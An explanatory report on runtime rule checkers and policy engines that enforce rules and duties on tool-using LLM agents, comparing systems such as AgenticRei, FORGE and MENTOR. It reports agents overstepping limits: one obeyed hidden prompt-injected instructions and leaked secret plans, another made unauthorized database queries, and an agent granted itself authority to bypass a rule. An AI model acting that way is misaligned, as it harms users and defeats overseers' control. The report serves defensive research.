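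| Guidance | Followed the norm | Followed it and reached the goal | Failed to identify the norm | Sacrificed the norm or the goal for the other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.7% | 20.3% | 47.3% | 6.8% |
| Broad category | 43.9% | 34.5% | 32.8% | 18.0% |
| Specific rule | 63.8% | 50.6% | 12.5% | 21.9% |

(The last two columns give the share of all trials that failed mainly for that reason.)

The models never washed the dishes they had used or returned a shared object unless the instructions prompted them. When told the specific rule, they washed the dishes in 42.7% of trials and returned the object in 50.0%, so they were often able to comply. But more than a third of all plans broke the norm even when the model was told exactly what it was, which is a good reason to check plans separately instead of relying on the planner to follow its instructions.

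Zhao and colleagues then gave Gemini 3 Pro other kinds of help:

| Help given to Gemini 3 Pro | Reached the goal | Followed the norm |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77.6% | 21.6% |
| Five general norms retrieved from a large database | 83.6% | 24.5% |
| A cue from a small model trained to spot relevant norms | 74.2% | 50.2% |
| A description of the relevant facts, with no norm stated | 67.5% | 67.1% |
| The specific rule | 74.9% | 70.4% |

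Describing the relevant facts worked almost as well as stating the rule, while retrieving general norms made little difference. This suggests that the model had already learned most of the norms but failed to identify when they applied. The comparison somewhat favors the descriptions, though, because people wrote them and chose which facts to include. Mentioning that a cup belongs to someone else, for example, is a strong hint. The retrieved norms may also have been poor matches for the scenes, since nobody independently checked their relevance.

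The scenes are synthetic and short, and Zhao and colleagues warn that their norms aren't universal. Whether a guest should wash the dishes after a meal depends on the household, so a robot that always did it would sometimes offend its host. Asking the host would help more than a longer rule book.

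## How do rule checkers for language-model agents handle new duties?

A language model only produces text. It becomes an agent when a program lets it use tools, such as a function that opens a patient's file. The model writes the name of a tool and its arguments, the program runs the tool, and the model reads the result before writing its next call. The rule checker usually receives each call before the tool runs, and either passes it on or sends back a refusal.

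A checker in this position works even if the model ignores its instructions. In *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026) asked an agent to summarize a document that contained hidden instructions to email top-secret plans to an outsider. Although its prompt prohibited leaking data, the agent sent the plans in all five trials. When a checker examined the agent's calls, no plans leaked. A call that the rules allow but that creates a duty is harder to handle.

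### What policy engines do with duties

Many checkers for agents build on policy engines that companies already use to control access to data, such as Amazon's Cedar and Open Policy Agent, which has a rule language called Rego. These engines determine whether the rules allow a request. According to Joshi and colleagues, neither Cedar nor Rego has a construct for duties. If an action must be logged, for example, a policy writer has to write a separate rule that checks whether the logging has happened, and then connect it by hand to the rule that allows the action.

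For the clinic, this would mean recording when the agent opened each file and when it wrote each entry, and adding a rule that blocks access to further files while an entry is overdue. The clinic would also need a timer outside the engine, because an engine that only answers requests can't detect that a deadline has passed until it receives a request.

Joshi and colleagues put an older standard, XACML, in the same group. This is only partly fair, because version 3.0, from the standards body OASIS, lets a policy attach obligations to a decision. One component applies the rules, and another, the enforcement point, controls access to the resource. If a permit comes with obligations, the enforcement point may grant access only if it understands them and "can and will discharge" them.

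On paper, this is the test the clinic needs. If the enforcement point has to write the log entry itself, it can't do so at 10:00, so it must refuse to open the file. But XACML doesn't specify how to find out whether an obligation can be met. Its obligations also fall on the enforcement point, which fulfils them before granting access, so nothing tracks a duty that the agent must perform later. (In a draft of version 4.0, OASIS merges obligations and optional advice into one "notice" element, with a flag to tell them apart.)

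The XACML standard also leaves users to define what each obligation means. In *XACML 3.0 Obligations*, a 2012 discussion on the standard's mailing list, one participant notes that a duty to send an email could mean that the email has been queued, that it has been sent, or that a signed acknowledgement has come back.

The Open Digital Rights Language (ODRL) also has duties. In W3C's *ODRL Information Model 2.2*, a duty attached to a permission is a precondition. For example, a listener must pay €5 before playing a song. Under W3C's draft guide to evaluating ODRL policies, the permission stays inactive until the payment appears in the record of past actions. Writing the clinic's audit rule this way would change it, because the agent would have to log each access *before* opening the file.

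ODRL also allows obligations that don't depend on a permission, with consequences for missing them, such as a $100 fine for supplying data late. It requires whoever owes a duty to be able to perform it but, like XACML, gives no method for checking this. Both standards have duties, but neither provides a way to register a duty when an action triggers it, track its deadline and respond if the agent misses it, so Joshi and colleagues are right on this narrower point.

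### AgenticRei

Joshi and colleagues built that machinery into AgenticRei, a checker they described in June 2026. It handles each call in three steps:

1. **Extract.** It reduces the call to a subject, an action and a resource, such as (records agent, open, patient's file). It also discards any credentials from issuers that the policy doesn't trust.
2. **Evaluate.** A logic engine returns "permit", "prohibit" or "default deny". The last of these covers requests that no rule permits, as well as errors and timeouts. A permit comes with any duties that the policy attaches to it.
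3. **Apply.** If the verdict is "permit", the tool runs, and AgenticRei adds the text of the duty to the result that the model reads. It also registers the duty with a deadline and raises an alert if the agent misses it.

A policy can also waive a duty. In a banking example, an agent that makes a large payment must report it to the authorities within 15 days unless the other party belongs to an exempt class.

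Each decision took less than 10 milliseconds on a single machine, and the engine's query took less than one millisecond of that. The engine is fast partly because it works out the consequences of the rules when it loads them, and those rules contain nothing about the current session.

AgenticRei does not test whether the agent can meet a duty before permitting the action that creates it. In one example, an agent may install software only if it accepts a duty to notify the company's head of information security. But in the process Joshi and colleagues describe, the agent learns of this duty only from the result of the installation, when it is too late to decline.

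At the clinic, AgenticRei would permit the agent to open the file at 10:00 and require it to write an entry by 10:01. It would then refuse the entry because of the maintenance rule, and at 10:01 it would alert the managers to a predictable violation. An accountability check would need information the engine doesn't have, including pending duties and the maintenance schedule. The check should be fast enough, since Pontual's version can run in milliseconds.

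Another limit of the prototype is that it matches the names of credential issuers without verifying signatures. Joshi and colleagues are still connecting it to production software. They also haven't decided what should count as proof that an agent has met a duty, though they suggest signed receipts. *The Detour Is the Danger* (2026) describes a stricter approach for agents that modify files. Its checker verifies that an identical copy of the original exists, rather than accepting a call to a backup tool as proof of a backup.

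### Reminding the agent or holding the action back

AgenticRei relies on the model to read about its duty and act on it, but there is little direct evidence of how often models do this. Palumbo and colleagues tested a drug-safety system whose agents needed a supervisor's approval before consulting a government database. With only prompts to guide them, the agents broke this rule in all 15 trials, making 40 unauthorized queries. That duty came before the action, whereas a log entry comes after it. Zhao and colleagues' dishwashing scenes are a closer match, and models usually failed to comply in those even when told the specific rule. Neither study measured how often models make required log entries, but both suggest that stating a duty in text is a weak safeguard.

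A checker can instead hold an action back until the agent's plan includes what the action will require. Bouchekir, Safin and Bueno Momcilovic (2026), in *From Natural Language Policies to Executable Obligations*, built a checker like this for a car's voice assistant. One rule requires the assistant to close every window that is more than 20% open when it turns on the air conditioning. Suppose the driver's window is 25% open, the passenger's is fully open, and the rear windows are closed and 10% open. If the assistant proposes only to turn on the air conditioning, the checker proceeds as follows:

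1. It estimates the state of the car after the proposed actions.
2. It lists the actions that the rules would then require, leaving out any that the assistant has already performed or proposed.
3. It sends the draft back with the missing calls, which here are to close the driver's and passenger's windows.

The assistant can revise its draft a limited number of times before anything runs. Because the checker simulates the draft itself, it would also detect a proposal to open all the windows to 50% at the same time.

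In a competition with 30 hidden tasks and three attempts at each, the system completed 80.0% of tasks at least once, compared with 66.7% for the organizers' baseline. It succeeded on all three attempts for 53.3% of tasks, compared with 50.0% for the baseline, a difference of one task. It also used more tokens per attempt (362,000, compared with the baseline's 82,000) and took longer per turn (19.2 seconds, compared with 3.2).

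This approach resembles combining opening a file and logging the access into one operation. It would have helped at the clinic, where the draft would have had to contain both calls. The checker could have rejected the draft for including a log entry that the maintenance rule forbids, before the agent opened the file. But a duty that falls due next week can't go into today's draft, so it needs another method.

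### Rules about the past

*Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) sorts policies by the information a checker needs: the current call alone, data from earlier in the task, the time since an event, or the meaning of free text. None of these classes concerns what the agent must still do.

FORGE, a checker that Palumbo and colleagues first described in February 2026, is designed for rules that depend on what has already happened, so it can permit an email tool in one conversation and forbid it in another. It records every message, tool call and result in a graph, with arrows from each event to the later events it may have influenced. Its policies are if–then rules written in a language called Datalog. One rule blocks an email to an outsider if it depends on both untrusted input and secret data. The labels "untrusted" and "secret" spread along the arrows, so a summary of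 a secret file also counts as secret.

The main results were:

| Measure | Without FORGE | With FORGE |
|---|---|---|
| Drug-safety trials that followed the approval rule | 0 of 15 | 15 of 15 |
| Airline customer-service tasks completed | 74.7% | 81.5% |
| Retail customer-service tasks completed | 86.3% | 87.4% |
| Attacks that succeeded on AgentDojo | 14.1% | 0.9% |
| Ordinary AgentDojo tasks completed | 83.7% | 62.5% |

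(AgentDojo is a benchmark in which text hidden in tool results tries to divert the agent. In both columns, the program also repeated the user's request after each batch of results.)

In customer service, refusals helped agents complete more tasks, probably because an agent could correct a mistake before it changed the database. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) also finds that blocking calls can raise success rates by preventing silent errors that would make a task unrecoverable. On AgentDojo, however, agents protected from attacks completed about a quarter fewer ordinary tasks. In the airline tests, the median decision took less than a millisecond.

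FORGE can enforce duties that come *before* an action. For example, it stopped a coding assistant from publishing its changes until security scans had covered every recent edit. Palumbo and colleagues list time-bounded obligations as a future extension, and for now an author has to manage the timestamps by hand. The clinic could write a rule that uses the history to limit missing entries:

$$\text{deny}(a) \leftarrow \text{opens}(a) \land \text{opened}(f) \land \neg\,\text{logged}(f)$$

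This rule blocks any action $a$ that opens a file while an earlier file $f$ has no log entry. An agent that never wrote entries could open only one file, but the rule would still allow that first access at 10:00 because the history contains no unlogged access at that point.

### What "zero violations" covers

Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents*, report a result from October in which their checker reduced the share of simulated medical evacuation missions with a violation from 77% to zero.

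The checker combines three monitors, which examine where things are, what happened earlier and what free text means. For example, an aircraft with a protective medical marking may cross the front line, but not if a note in its manifest mentions ammunition. Before running a call, the checker applies it to a copy of the simulated world and blocks it if the result breaks a rule.

The 77% figure comes from 400 missions in one scenario, in which a fixed script, not a language model, chose the actions. The script tried to send each casualty's record to the fastest medical facility, without taking the rules on sharing records into account. Without the checker, it delivered every record but broke a rule in 308 missions. With the checker, it broke no rules and delivered 85% of the records. The checker refused an action in 308 missions, and in 248 of those (80.5%) the script still delivered the record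 lawfully. It abandoned the other 60 because no facility that satisfied the rules was within reach.

The recovery rate is more informative than the count of zero violations, which any working checker that simulates each call and refuses the forbidden ones should achieve. Most refusals didn't end the mission, and recovery took a median of two extra tool calls. But the script had a fixed response to each kind of refusal, and a language model might recover more or less often.

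Kekatos and colleagues also tested the checker on hand-written attacks against three agents, which handled evacuations, military supplies and personal data. On its stricter setting, the checker blocked all of these attacks and all of a larger set of randomly varied versions. The evacuation and supply agents faced only nine hand-written attacks each, and the supply attacks were deliberate copies of the evacuation ones. In a separate test, a small language model given malicious instructions reached the forbidden state in 6 of 12 missions without the checker and in none of 12 with it. Even with no malicious instructions, the checker refused an average of 4.6 calls per mission.

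Zero violations means that no monitored call broke any of the checker's rules. Kekatos and colleagues found two ways to get around the rules in their own system. Three tools could put a record in a forbidden place without triggering the rule about locations. The agent could also grant itself the authority to release a record, which satisfied the rule requiring that authority. They fixed both problems, but any new tool could introduce another.

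The count also leaves out duties to do something in the future, because none of the rules has that form, so the 60 abandoned deliveries count as fully compliant. One policy says that urgent casualties should be evacuated within an hour, but the checker enforces it as a condition for take-off. An aircraft that is ready after 61 minutes must therefore stay on the ground, which prevents the evacuation the policy was meant to ensure. The checker also finds no violation if the aircraft never takes off.

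### Checking whether compliance is still possible

Anand, Chatzi and colleagues (2026), in *MENTOR*, describe a checker that tests before each call whether the agent could still finish the task in compliance with the whole rule book. In their main example, an agent that books business trips must check the distance before booking and may not book flights of less than 500 km. A trip request also creates a duty to obtain a confirmed booking, which they call an "open duty" until the agent meets it.

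MENTOR adapts the extension of shielding in *Follow the STARs*. It prepares for a rule book once and can then use the result for every task:

1. Language models translate the rule book into formulas about the order of events, and compare the formulas' verdicts with their own on sample runs.
2. Software turns the formulas into a game between the agent and its environment, like the games used for shielding.
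3. At each position in the game, the software marks a call as unsafe if it breaks a rule or makes a later violation unavoidable. It marks a call as progressing if it helps to meet an open duty.
4. During a task, MENTOR blocks unsafe calls and suggests progressing ones. The agent can't declare the task finished while a duty is open.

The last step offers a way to handle duties without deadlines, because the end of the task serves as the deadline. The agent can still delay by making harmless calls that achieve nothing. Anand and colleagues tested MENTOR on eight domains from three benchmarks. Small open models with the checker followed the rules better than proprietary models without it.

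*Soteria* (2026) instead verifies the agent's whole plan before the agent starts, which can also cover later duties. Because some requirements may remain unverified and the agent may depart from its plan, a second checker tests each call against only the history so far.

All the systems in the following table inspect the current call. They differ in what else they consider:

| System | What has already happened | Duties that the action creates | Whether those duties can be met |
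|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar and Rego | Only if the author supplies it | No | No |
| XACML 3.0 | Only if the author supplies it | Yes, for the enforcement point | Required, but with no method |
| Joshi and colleagues' AgenticRei | No | Yes, with deadlines | No |
| Bouchekir and colleagues' checker | Yes | Yes, if due in the same turn | Not beyond that turn |
| Palumbo and colleagues' FORGE | Yes, including what influenced what | No | No |
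| Kekatos and colleagues' checker | Yes | No | No |
| Anand and colleagues' MENTOR | Yes | Yes, until the task ends | Yes, based on the order of calls |

MENTOR's test looks ahead only at which tools the agent may use, and checks their arguments separately at each call. It could therefore approve a step that leaves the right tool available but no permitted arguments for it. It also cannot guarantee that the agent will meet every duty, since an airline, for example, may never confirm a booking.

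MENTOR's formulas also describe the order of events but not how many seconds pass between them. To refuse the clinic's request at 10:00, the game would need a counter for the 60-second deadline and a model of the maintenance schedule. Anand and colleagues acknowledge that agreement on sample runs doesn't prove that the translation captured every requirement. If the language models left out the audit rule, MENTOR would let the agent open files and finish its tasks without writing an audit entry.
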